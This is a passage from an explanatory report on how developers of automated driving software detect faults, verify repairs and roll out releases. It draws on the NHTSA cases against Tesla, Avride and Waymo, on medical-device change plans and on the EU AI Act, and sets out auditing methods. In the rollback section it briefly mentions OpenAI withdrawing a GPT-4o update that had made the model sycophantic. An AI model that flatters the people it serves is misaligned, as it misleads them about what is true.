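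An archive contains only failures that a trigger or a person noticed. The developer therefore also needs clips of ordinary driving, which cars record at random moments. The SHRP 2 researchers collected a baseline of this kind to compare crashes and near-crashes with normal driving. Reviewers who don't know which release was driving could check the fleet's clips for speeding, late braking and failures that the driver missed. The clips could also supply labels for the performance tests.

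Reviewers can find common faults by watching a small sample of driving. If they watch 3,000 one-minute clips, or 50 hours, and find no example of a fault, they can be 95% confident that it occurs less than about once in 1,000 minutes, or once every 500 miles at 30 miles an hour. The sample therefore can't rule out rare but deadly faults. The developer can record more often at night or near schools, as long as it gives those clips less weight when calculating fleet-wide rates.

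### The cost of withholding safety data

Data held in the archive could have prevented a crash if it had been used for training. The harm from withholding it depends on how many similar examples remain. If we assume that the error rate is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of examples, withholding a fifth of them raises it by about 8%. For a fault with 5,000 clips, a much smaller share would still make a good test and would raise the error rate less. If there are only five clips, the one in the archive might be the only one filmed at night. Withholding the random sample does much less harm, because most of it shows routine driving that the fleet can easily record again.

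A developer could reserve incidents for testing for a fixed period, such as two major releases, then train on them and reserve newer ones. For rare and severe incidents, it could withhold a smaller share, or train on all of them and test on re-enactments at a different place and time of day. Re-enactments are a weaker test than incidents nobody has studied, because they reflect what engineers think caused the failure.

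The separate team could also tell engineers that the software is failing at, say, railway crossings at dusk, without showing them the clips. The engineers could then use triggers to collect new examples from the fleet. Telling them reveals some information about the test, but lets them start fixing a dangerous fault immediately. If the sealed clips are the only way to fix an urgent problem, the developer should use them, record that it did, and stop counting them as independent evidence.

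## Tracing a signal to its cause and checking the repair

Many alerts turn out to have a dull explanation. Nine of the first ten signals from the CDC's rapid vaccine monitoring were false, so a developer should do the cheap checks first:

1. Check the data for duplicates, late reports and changes in how the cars record crashes.
2. Read the cases and watch the recordings.
3. Look for other explanations, such as different roads, worse weather or new kinds of user.
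4. Test the suspected cause, in simulation or by comparing cars on different releases.
5. Act, by restricting where the system works, restoring the old release or sending out a repair.
6. Verify that the repair worked and broke nothing else.

A team can start one step before finishing the previous one. If the alert concerns children around school buses, the developer should restrict the system near schools on the first day and look for the cause afterwards.

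### Checking the count and watching the videos

Even the number of crashes can be uncertain. In May 2026 NHTSA began investigating Avride, a small company whose automated cars carry some Uber passengers in Dallas with an operator in the driver's seat. NHTSA's opening document, *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), counts 16 crashes but lists 18 reports, three of which share a report number and are probably versions of one report. Avride's later recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (NHTSA, 2026), lists 21 incidents. Using 21 instead of 16 would raise the calculated crash rate by 31%.

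NHTSA's staff then watched video of each crash. Some cars had changed lanes into a vehicle beside them, some had failed to slow for a vehicle ahead, and others had hit objects that partly blocked the lane. These may be three faults with separate causes, so a repair for the first might not help with the others.

### Stopping, restarting and replaying

In drug investigations, dechallenge means stopping a suspected drug to see whether the harm eases, and rechallenge means restarting it to see whether the harm returns. A scale that Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981 assigns points to such evidence. The man who developed jaundice after starting a blood-pressure tablet gets 2 points for that timing, 1 because the jaundice cleared when he stopped the drug, 1 because doctors have published similar cases, and 2 because tests found no other cause. His total of 6 makes the drug a "probable" cause.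 If tests had found a hepatitis virus, the last 2 points would become −1, and the total of 3 would make the drug only a "possible" cause.

If the jaundice returned when he restarted the tablet, his score would rise by another 2 points. Doctors seldom try this on purpose after a severe reaction, because a second one could kill the patient.

The fleet version of dechallenge is rollback, which returns the cars to the previous release. If the new kind of crash then disappears while the roads and drivers stay the same, the release probably caused it. Rollback doesn't identify which part of the release was responsible. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update, it removed the new reward signal and several other changes together. Rollback also brings back every fault the new release had fixed, so a developer has to judge which set of faults is worse.

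Engineers can do the fleet version of a rechallenge without endangering anyone by replaying the recorded scene on both releases in a simulator. Suppose 9 of the 12 strikes on stationary objects in the earlier example remain after the data checks. The engineers replay each of the 9 scenes 100 times on each release, varying the sensor noise and the behaviour of other traffic.

| New release hits the object | Old release hits the object | Scenes | Likely explanation |
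|---|---|---|---|
| Often | Rarely | 6 | The new release introduced the fault or made it worse |
| Often | Often | 1 | The fault is older than the new release |
| Rarely | Rarely | 2 | The simulator lacks something, or a driver or damaged part contributed |

The six scenes are weaker evidence against the new release than they seem, because all nine scenes are ones in which that release had crashed. Two equally good releases will usually fail in different scenes, so the old one will tend to look better when tested on the new one's failures. The engineers should therefore replay the old release's crashes too. If the new release avoids most of those, the update may have removed some faults and introduced others.

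To narrow down the cause, engineers can swap one component at a time. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared after a change to how the software predicts other road users, so engineers could run the bus scenes with the old prediction component and everything else new. A single large network has no such component to swap. The developer can instead retrain it without the training clips it suspects, but training involves some randomness, so it needs more than one run with the clips and more than one without. Suppose three networks trained with the clips all fail at a railway crossing and three trained without them all pass. If the clips made no difference and three of the six networks failed, the failures would all be in the group trained with the clips only one time in 20.

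### Comparing cars on the two releases

A simulator may not reproduce how drivers and other road users respond to a release, so the developer also needs comparisons on the road. The usual problem with these is confounding, where the groups being compared also differ in something else that affects the crash rate.

| Comparison | Different owners and routes | Season | Novelty of the release |
|---|---|---|---|
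| Volunteers who get the release first, against everyone else in the same weeks | Still a problem | Removed | Still a problem |
| The same cars before and after the update | Mostly removed | Still a problem | Still a problem |
| Cars chosen at random to get the release first | Removed | Removed | Still a problem |
| Cars chosen at random to stay on the old release for months | Removed | Removed | Fades with time |

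Sending a release to early adopters first, as Tesla did with FSD v15, is a sensible way to find obvious faults. But it gives a biased estimate of how safe the release will be for everyone else, because early adopters may watch the software unusually closely or trust it too much.

In a random staged rollout, a computer randomly picks which cars are offered the release first. Some private owners put off installing updates, so the analyst should compare all the cars offered the release, including those that never installed it, with all those not yet offered it. Otherwise the comparison is again between keen owners and the rest. Suppose 60% of the offered cars install the release and it doubles their crash rate. If these cars drive as much as the others, the offered group's crash rate rises by 60%, and dividing that by 0.6 recovers the 100% increase among the cars that installed it.

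A robotaxi company can choose at random which cars get a new release, but it can still spoil the experiment by how it dispatches them. If it sends the updated cars only to quiet districts, their routes will differ from those of the other cars.

A held-back group stays on the old release after the rest of the fleet has been updated. The group's size strongly affects how precisely the two releases' crash rates can be compared. If a fleet has 200 crashes and the two releases are equally safe, a group with 5% of the fleet will have about 10 of them. The true ratio between the two crash rates could then be anywhere from about half to about twice the measured ratio. With an even split, the true ratio could be anywhere from roughly 24% below to 32% above the measured one.

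Comparing the same cars before and after an update removes lasting differences between owners, but winter may begin in the same month as the update. A held-back group of cars that don't get the update can correct for this. Suppose updated cars go from 1.00 crashes per million miles in October to 1.30 in December, a rise of 30%, while held-back cars go from 0.90 to 1.08, a rise of 20%. If winter affects both groups equally, the update accounts for a rise of only about 8% (1.30/1.20).

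None of these designs works for a very small fleet. By 8 August 2026, Avride had installed an extra collision warning on 60% of its cars and planned to finish by the end of the month. The crashes that prompted the investigation had occurred about three times a month. At that rate, the whole fleet would have had two or three more by the end of August, too few to show whether the warning helped, even if the rollout had been random.

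### The objection to holding cars back

A developer usually believes that its new release is safer, so keeping some cars on the old one seems to expose people to needless risk. These include pedestrians and other drivers, who never agreed to take part. A software rollout also usually lacks the ethics committee and signed consent forms that a drug trial has.

The best reply is that the developer doesn't yet know which release is safer. Staging already delays the software for some cars, and choosing their order at random adds no further delay. Deliberately holding the software back does have a downside, and the developer can estimate how large it is.

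Suppose a fleet drives 150 million miles a month with 0.28 injury crashes per million miles, and the developer keeps a fifth of the vehicles on the old release for a month. If the new release is 10% safer, holding those vehicles back causes about 0.8 extra injury crashes. If the new release doubles the crash rate, it causes about 34 extra injury crashes in the rest of the fleet, and comparing the two groups has about a 60% chance of revealing the increase by the end of the month. Holding vehicles back is worthwhile if the developer thinks an increase that large has even a modest chance of happening.

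This argument fails when the release repairs a known and dangerous fault, such as cars driving past stopped school buses. The developer should then update every car as fast as it safely can, rather than leave some unrepaired for a cleaner experiment, and rely on replay and before-and-after comparisons.

### Tesla's low-visibility crashes

NHTSA's investigation of FSD in glare, fog and dust shows how hard it can be to establish whether an update fixed a fault. In mid-2021 Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It added a degradation detection system, which should detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. The alleged defect is that this system fails to detect the problem or warns the driver too late. The dates below come from NHTSA's record of the investigation's first phase and its July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

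| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | A crash with FSD in use kills one person |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports the crash under the Standing General Order |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins developing an update to the degradation detection system |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, citing four crashes |
| April 2025 | Tesla says on an earnings call that "direct photon counting" solves the glare problem |
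| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, with nine incidents identified |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 further requests, with answers due by 12 August |

Seven months passed between the fatal crash and the report. NHTSA's summary doesn't include the date Tesla first learned of the crash, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the report was late. Work on the update began the day after the report, which suggests that preparing the report prompted the work, but the timing could be a coincidence.

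Tesla analysed the nine incidents and concluded that the update "may have affected" three of them if it had been installed. This is weak evidence that the repair works. An effect on a crash could mean preventing it, or only warning the driver a second earlier. Even if the update would have prevented all three, the other six would still have happened. With so few cases, the share of similar crashes that the update might affect could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 70%. The analysis also has the lopsided design described above. Because it covers only crashes on the old software, it can reveal improvements but not crashes that the update might cause.

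Comparing crash rates before and after the update would be better evidence, but in March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Limits in Tesla's data and labelling had also kept the company from identifying the relevant crashes uniformly, which could distort any comparison between years.

In its July letter, NHTSA asked for much of the missing information. For each crash in which FSD was engaged within the previous 15 seconds, it requested the software version and whether the car had either of two named updates. It also requested monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, and the expected and actual reduction in crashes from every relevant change. It did not ask for mileage by visibility or by release, so it still won't be possible to calculate an exact crash rate in fog.

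The upgraded investigation covers about 3.2 million cars, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related. The upgrade could provide the basis for a recall, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Intensified US Safety Probe Over ‘Full-Self Driving’*. NHTSA's concern in its March notice extended to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated", but in its July letter the agency still treated the defect as an allegation.

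### Avride and Waymo

The Avride case moved much faster. NHTSA opened it on 6 May 2026 after 16 crashes that caused property damage and one alleged minor injury. That summer, Avride reviewed the incidents and its records of near misses and operator takeovers, and on 19 August it filed a recall of 223 vehicles. It said its software could make inaccurate sideways movements "with high confidence", leaving the operator little time to react.

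Avride also said that it had already solved the problem. It released three updates between January and March that restricted lane changes, and finished installing them on 27 April, before the investigation opened. That may be true, but the filing gives no crash rates from before and after the updates. NHTSA's incidents date from December to April, so some of them may have happened on partly repaired software. The two official descriptions of the recall differ on which software was faulty. Avride's filing covers everything before the release of 14 July, while NHTSA (2026), in its acknowledgement, covers only versions before the first January update. If a car on February's software hit another vehicle while changing lanes, the crash would be evidence against the first repair under NHTSA's description, but an ordinary case of the defect under Avride's.

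Avride says its incidents have steadily declined relative to mileage, according to The Machine Record, an online register of AI incidents. Even if that is true, a lower overall rate wouldn't show that the lane-change repair caused the decline. The recall also doesn't cover the other behaviours that NHTSA saw in the videos, such as failing to slow for a stopped vehicle.

Waymo gave a clearer account of the cause in its school-bus recall. According to its filing with NHTSA, a safety committee decided on 30 October 2025 to send out the correction without waiting for the next scheduled release, and every affected car had it by 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations from 25 September to 14 November to the fault, an average of about 1.7 a week. If citations had continued at that rate, the chance of two school weeks without one would have been less than 4%. When a fault is this frequent,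 a developer can soon tell whether a repair has worked, as long as police and schools keep looking for violations.

The illegal passes nevertheless continued. By late January, Austin's school district had documented 23, four more than in November, according to Education Week (2026). The NTSB found that one of the later passes followed a remote worker's wrong answer, so the repair may have removed the original cause while others remained. Checking a repair therefore requires counting both occurrences of the specific fault and instances of the harm from any cause. Koopman concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully address the problem. That is true of the harm, even if the original fault is gone.

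*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA's inquiry into the recall covers 2,895 vehicles and is also meant to determine what caused the later incidents. Waymo's mileage gives a rough idea of what the agency's phrase "a majority" could mean. In October 2025 NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that pace, its cars drove roughly 18 million miles between the wide rollout of the faulty release and the end of the repair, and 100 million in the following year. If the rate of illegal passes had not changed, about 85% of them should have come after the repair, though summer holidays would lower that figure and a growing fleet would raise it. If the true share was 55%, that would suggest a large improvement, while 90% would suggest none.

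| | Tesla, low visibility | Avride, lane changes | Waymo, school buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | About 3.2 million | 223 | 3,067 |
| Known events | 9 crashes, one fatal | 16 crashes in the wider investigation, one minor injury | 12 citations, no collisions |
| Repair fully installed | Unknown to NHTSA in March 2026 | 27 April 2026 | 17 November 2025 |
| Recall filed | None by July 2026 | 19 August 2026 | 10 December 2025 |
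| Public evidence that the repair worked | Tesla's analysis of nine incidents | Avride's statement | No linked citations after 14 November, but illegal passes continued |

Ownership explains only part of the difference. Avride and Waymo own every affected car and can look up its software, while Tesla's cars belong to customers and span several generations of hardware. But Tesla's cars report their software versions and crashes to the company, so ownership doesn't explain why NHTSA was still asking for basic dates two years after work on the update began.

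### Testing the repair on old cases

Retraining can change a network's response to every scene, including scenes unrelated to the fault, whereas correcting one rule by hand leaves most of the software unchanged. The developer therefore has to test a retrained repair on the new failure, on variations the network didn't train on, and on every fault that earlier releases had fixed.

A repaired release can have a higher average score and still fail cases that the current release passes. Suppose a developer keeps 2,000 old cases, of which the current release passes 1,900 and the repaired release passes 1,920. The repair may have fixed 50 cases and broken 30 others. If several of those 30 involve pedestrians at night, the developer should not ship it. Software engineers call such new failures regressions. NHTSA noticed that Tesla uses the word often in its internal documents, and has asked Tesla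 to define it and provide any comparisons between versions.

Some repairs make another kind of error more common. Suppose visibility is poor in 100 of every 10,000 minutes of driving. A detector catches 60 of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 2% of the clear ones. Engineers make it more sensitive, and it then catches 90 of the poor minutes but raises a false alarm in 5% of the clear ones.

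| | Poor visibility caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 198 | 23% |
| After | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Drivers may learn to ignore the more sensitive detector, or the car may brake unnecessarily more often. Conversely, a developer that trains its software to stop braking for harmless glare may teach it to overlook real obstacles in glare. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked what the company had changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and what trade-offs it had observed. The same day, the agency closed a separate investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

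The warning also needs testing. In 2024 Tesla changed its degraded-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A better detector won't help much if the driver doesn't notice the alert. Replaying camera footage through the driving network wouldn't show whether drivers notice it, so this has to be tested with people.

### What a recall means when the remedy is a release

In the United States, a recall is a company's formal notice that its vehicles have a safety defect, together with a remedy. Companies often fix software before they issue this notice. Waymo's safety board decided on the school-bus recall 15 days after the last car received the correction, and Avride filed almost four months after its main repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, on an earlier Waymo recall for cars that hit gates and chains, covers software that Waymo had replaced in November 2024,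 about six months before it filed.

A recall filed after the repair puts the faulty versions, the cause and the dates on the public record. Without it, even the regulator may not know that a repair exists. A week after Waymo had updated its last car, Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, was still asking the company by email whether it had a software fix and would file a recall for it. Her office has since asked Tesla to state whether it will file a recall for each relevant update and, if not, to give its technical or legal reasons.

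A company may also issue a recall before it has finished the repair. Waymo's construction-zone recall of June 2026 covered 3,871 vehicles, and the company began sending an update on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). In November it recalled 4,488 robotaxis after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that Waymo had no final software remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways. That restriction is a safe response, and it is easier to verify than a new network because anyone can see whether a robotaxi is on a freeway.

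Installation takes longer to confirm in privately owned cars. Rivian, an American maker of electric vehicles, released an update to fix a driver-assistance defect, and more than 99% of the affected cars had installed it by the time of a related recall, according to CBT News' *Rivian recalls more than 24,000 EVs over highway assist software defect*. The company was still urging the remaining owners to update. That percentage measures how many cars have the update and doesn't show whether the update works.

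A software remedy can also disappear. A new brake part stays in the car until somebody removes it, but the next software release replaces the whole network, and retraining may bring the old fault back. Some of Waymo's later school-bus incidents could in principle have this cause. NHTSA can check this only if it knows which release was involved in each incident. The developer should therefore test every later release on the scenes from the recall.

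## Regulating changing products and auditing their monitoring

Safety rules are usually designed for products that stay the same after a regulator approves them, but a fleet-trained system can change every few weeks. Requiring fresh approval for each release would also delay repairs, so cars would drive for longer with a fault like Waymo's school-bus error. If releases needed no approval, regulators could act only after something had gone wrong. As a compromise, medical-device regulators can approve a set of future changes along with the product.

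### Approving changes in advance

An American manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law explicitly let the agency accept a predetermined change control plan instead, as Al-Faruque explains in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (2026). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in it without another submission.

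The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes and the performance each should reach.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and send out the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination.

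One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under the plan, the manufacturer can release a retrained model if it raises fewer false alarms and still detects nearly as many unstable patients as the original did. But if the new model can also predict instability before it starts, the manufacturer can't advertise that ability without a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing it.

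If a change fails its test for reasons connected with the plan, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. Departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell. The FDA also suggests that manufacturers explain how they will track adverse events for each update and when they would roll devices back to an earlier version.

Fibresolve, which reads lung scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease, has been through this process. Its first version used only the scan, and the second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer.

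| | First version | Second version | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan required strong evidence that the new version was no more than 10 percentage points worse on either measure. The new version passed easily, but the test doesn't show that it is better, since both intervals include zero. It identified three more patients and produced three fewer false positives.

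A 10-point margin can also let a worse version pass. With an interval of the same width, a version that identified three fewer patients than the original would have passed. If the manufacturer compared each update only with the one before, three updates could each lose four points and pass, leaving the device 12 points worse than the one the FDA reviewed. The FDA therefore recommends comparing every update with both the original and the latest version.

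A carmaker could write a similar plan for retraining on more clips of sun glare, with pass marks for missed hazards and for unnecessary braking. A largely new driving network would fit such a plan much less well, because nobody could list its changes in advance. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that the FDA's plans don't permit "unrestricted model replacement". A vehicle regulator that took this approach would probably have to review major releases as new products.

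The FDA's reissued guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of regulators from several countries, finished its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) in August. According to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), the IMDRF document covers all medical software and assumes that the product's intended use won't change. Also in August, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

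### Europe's AI Act

Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, if a "high-risk" AI system keeps learning after its release, the developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. It is unclear how far this covers a system that the developer freezes between releases, although batch retraining can create the same kind of feedback loop.

Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents within the deadlines given earlier. Serious incidents include violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the definition leaves out near misses, so a takeover that prevents a crash would not count.

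A developer must also have a high-risk system assessed again after a "substantial modification", unless the developer described the change in the original assessment. This resembles the FDA's approach, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need a safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Cars are mostly outside these articles. The Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, which the European Commission must bring closer to the Act's requirements when it revises them.

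### Vehicle rules at the United Nations and in the United States

The EU, Japan and many other countries apply United Nations vehicle regulations. Under this system, a public authority approves each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates. The manufacturer must show that it can identify the software in each vehicle, check what an update affects and recover safely if installation fails. If the update affects something the approval covers, the manufacturer must ask the authority to extend the approval.

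Regulation 156 mainly checks the manufacturer's process and doesn't test whether a retrained network drives better than the last one. Regulation 171, in force since 2024, goes further for driver assistance by requiring manufacturers to monitor their systems in use and report safety problems to the authority. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation that would extend in-service monitoring to automated driving systems more broadly, and scheduled a final vote for June. UN vehicle regulations take effect at least six months after adoption, so this one could not apply to manufacturers before the end of 2026.

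American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. NHTSA doesn't approve vehicles before sale or approve later software updates, and no federal standard tests whether driving software recognises a stopped school bus. A company can therefore send out an update overnight, whether it makes an urgent repair or introduces a new fault.

| | First version | Retrained version | Monitoring | Status in December 2026 |
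|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI medical devices in the US | FDA review, for most of them | No new submission for changes listed in the plan | Manufacturer's plan and adverse event reports | In use |
| High-risk AI in the EU | Assessment against the AI Act | New assessment after a substantial, unplanned change | Written plan and serious incident reports | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Vehicles under UN rules | Approval by a public authority | Extended approval if the update affects what the approval covers | Reports on driver assistance in use | In force, with a broader rule for automated driving to follow |
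| Vehicles in the US | Certification by the manufacturer | No approval | Crash reports and defect investigations | In force, with a permanent reporting rule planned |

### Replaying old faults and inserting new ones

A monitoring plan can satisfy the rules and still miss dangerous faults. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, argue that American and European medical rules leave the central questions open, such as which measurements should trigger a rollback and how much decline is acceptable. Even without answers in the rules, an auditor can test whether the monitoring works.

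The easiest test of a monitor uses faults that have already been found. The auditor restores the monitor's settings from before the fault and feeds it past data in the order it arrived, including late reports. For Waymo's school-bus fault, the auditor would check whether the monitor raised an alert before 30 October 2025, when the company decided to send out the correction. The auditor must remove any counter for illegal school-bus passes that engineers added after the fault, because it would make the monitor look far better than it was.

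Replay tends to overestimate performance even when the auditor does it properly, because it includes only faults that were discovered. The auditor should therefore also insert artificial faults. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

Suppose an auditor wants to simulate a doubling of kerb strikes in a release that should have about nine a month. The auditor draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean nine and adds that many strikes to a copy of the data, spread across the release's miles. The monitoring team doesn't know which release the auditor chose.

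An auditor who inserts artificial crashes as finished records tests only the statistics. Inserting them as altered sensor recordings at the start of the process also tests whether the triggers, the crash detector and the labellers recognise the event. The auditor needs a sealed list of every insertion so that no artificial crash ends up in a report to NHTSA or in the training data.

Afdideh and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a monitor for software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After several rounds of ordinary data, they fed it engineered problems, and it responded to each one as intended. In the most severe test, they corrupted both the patient data and the labels. The retrained model detected only 43% of sepsis cases, compared with 72% for the initial model, and the monitor rejected it. But the area under the ROC curve, a common summary measure, fell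 only from 0.922 to 0.912, so a monitor that relied on that measure alone might have accepted the model.

The researchers acknowledge that catching engineered faults mainly shows that the monitor follows its rules, so they also tested its drift detector on real data from two hospitals. With batches of at least 500 patients, it flagged every batch from the second hospital and raised no false alarms on batches from the first. That is encouraging, but 100 batches without a false alarm would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3%, and resampling the same patients makes the result even less certain. The detector also responds only to changes in the inputs, and those changes may be harmless.

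### Outcomes that the release cannot affect

An auditor can test for false alarms using negative controls, which are outcomes that a release can't plausibly change. Examples for a robotaxi include a stone chipping the windscreen and another driver hitting the car while it is parked and empty. If these outcomes appear to rise with a new release, the comparison is flawed, perhaps because the updated cars drive on different roads or their sensors record more minor impacts.

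If the auditor tests 20 negative controls, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about one should set off an alert. Eight alerts would be very hard to explain by chance. The auditor can also use the controls to estimate the size of the error. If the controls rise by 30% on average and pedestrian strikes rise by 40%, the release may account for an increase of only about 8% (1.40/1.30).

Drug-safety researchers have tested their methods with reference sets, which are lists of known harms and apparent non-harms. In 2013 an American project called the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership published a set of 399 pairs, each matching a drug with liver injury, kidney injury, heart attack or bleeding in the upper gut. The project judged that the drug caused the problem in 165 pairs and found no evidence of a link in the other 234.

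The researchers used health records to test how well each statistical method separated the two groups. Methods that compared the same patients' time on and off a drug did particularly well. But the methods' 95% confidence intervals generally missed the presumed true value much more than 5% of the time. In 2014 Schuemie and colleagues used negative controls to estimate how such errors affected published drug studies. They concluded that at least 54% of the statistically significant findings they examined were not significant after correction.

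Reference sets contain mistakes too. Hauben and colleagues later found evidence that about a sixth of the project's non-harms might be real harms. The known harms may also be unusually easy to detect, because doctors already look for them. There have been few recalls for driving software, so a reference set for fleets would be much smaller, and auditors would have to rely more on inserted faults.

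### Comparing raw logs with filed reports

None of these tests would reveal that a company had left real crashes out of its reports. To find missing crashes, the auditor needs access to the raw logs, as they were before the company's software classified any events as crashes. A random hour of driving will almost never contain a crash, so the auditor should sample from events such as sudden changes in speed, lost connections and calls to roadside assistance.

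Suppose the auditor finds 300 events that meet NHTSA's reporting criteria and the company never reported six of them. The estimated share of missing reports is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. Even this small share would be serious if all six events involved pedestrians. The auditor should also start from police reports and look for the same events in the logs.

### A worked audit

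Suppose an auditor inserts 20 faults over a year. The monitor finds 14 of them, after a median of 5 million miles, and raises three false alarms.

| Measure | Result | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 14/20 = 70% | The 95% confidence interval is about 46% to 88% |
| Median delay for the faults it found | 5 million miles | The median for all 20 faults would be longer, because the monitor never found six |
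| False alarms | 3 a year | The long-term average could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 |

The 70% detection rate depends heavily on which faults the auditor chose. If ten of them made a type of crash ten times as frequent and the other ten only doubled its frequency, the monitor might have found all of the large increases and four of the small ones. It would then be poor at catching gradual decline despite its overall rate, so the auditor should report the rate for each size of fault separately.

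Whether an alert after 5 million miles is soon enough depends on how quickly the fleet covers that distance. In 2025 Tesla's customers drove that far on FSD in a day or less, while a few hundred robotaxis might take three or four months and go through several releases along the way. If a fault doubled a rate of 0.28 injury crashes per million miles, there would be about 1.4 extra injury crashes in the 5 million miles before the alert.

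Three false alarms a year is a light workload. If the fleet had four real faults a year, the monitor would find about 2.8 of them, so nearly half of its alerts would be real. That share is much higher than in the CDC's early vaccine monitoring, so the developer could probably make the monitor more sensitive. If a lower threshold caught 17 of the 20 faults and produced eight false alarms a year, most safety teams should accept the extra work.

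A regulator could require the developer to explain the six misses, fix the monitor and repeat the test with new faults. It could limit each new release to part of the fleet until the monitor passed. It could also require monthly crash and mileage totals for every release so its own staff could check the results.

NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites a federal law that lets the agency order any person to file reports or answer specific questions. That power should be enough to demand mileage, software versions and the results of a company's own tests, but forcing a company to admit an outside auditor might require new legislation.

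### Burden, secrecy and privacy

Companies object that reporting takes staff away from other work. NHTSA allows two hours for each crash report, or about 170 to 190 hours a year for an average company, but the total varies widely between companies. If Tesla files 85% of the Level 2 reports, it needs about 6,300 hours a year, or roughly three full-time employees. This is a small burden for a company of Tesla's size, but an audit with inserted faults would cost more and would strain a start-up with 50 cars much more than Tesla. A regulator could reasonably require full audits only above a certain mileage and give smaller fleets a simpler test.

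Badly designed rules can also delay useful products and discourage investment, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned the FDA in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). This applies to cars too, since delaying a safer release leads to avoidable deaths. It is a better argument against requiring approval for every release than against auditing, which can be done while the cars are on the road.

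Companies have the strongest case for trade secrecy over their raw logs and triggers. These show which rare situations a company has collected and how it finds them, and a competitor could save years of work by copying them. Crash and mileage totals for each release reveal much less. The FDA recommends a similar division for change plans. It asks manufacturers to publish summaries of the planned changes, tests and performance requirements, but lets them leave out trade secrets. A vehicle regulator could similarly publish audit results and let only the auditor see the logs.

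Privacy is harder to protect, because a car's recordings can show faces, number plates and where its owner lives. Sidhu and colleagues caution that logging user data raises privacy concerns even when organisations remove names or combine records. Pedestrians never agreed to be recorded, but they have the most to lose if nobody checks whether the software hits people. A company can report monthly totals without sharing video, and an auditor can watch a small sample of recordings on the company's premises without taking copies.

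The remaining dispute is over who should hold the data. Developers argue that they understand their own logs best and that copying them to a government server would create a target for hackers. Critics reply that a company under investigation shouldn't control the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues favour an approach they call "trust but verify", which includes outside evaluation and legal protection for evaluators and whistleblowers.

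The best arrangement is probably to leave the raw logs with the developer, require it to keep them for a fixed period, and let the auditor choose the sample. Each day, the developer could send the regulator a cryptographic hash of its logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them later. The hash would reveal nothing about the logs' contents, but it couldn't show that a log was complete when the developer made it, so the auditor would still need police and insurance records.
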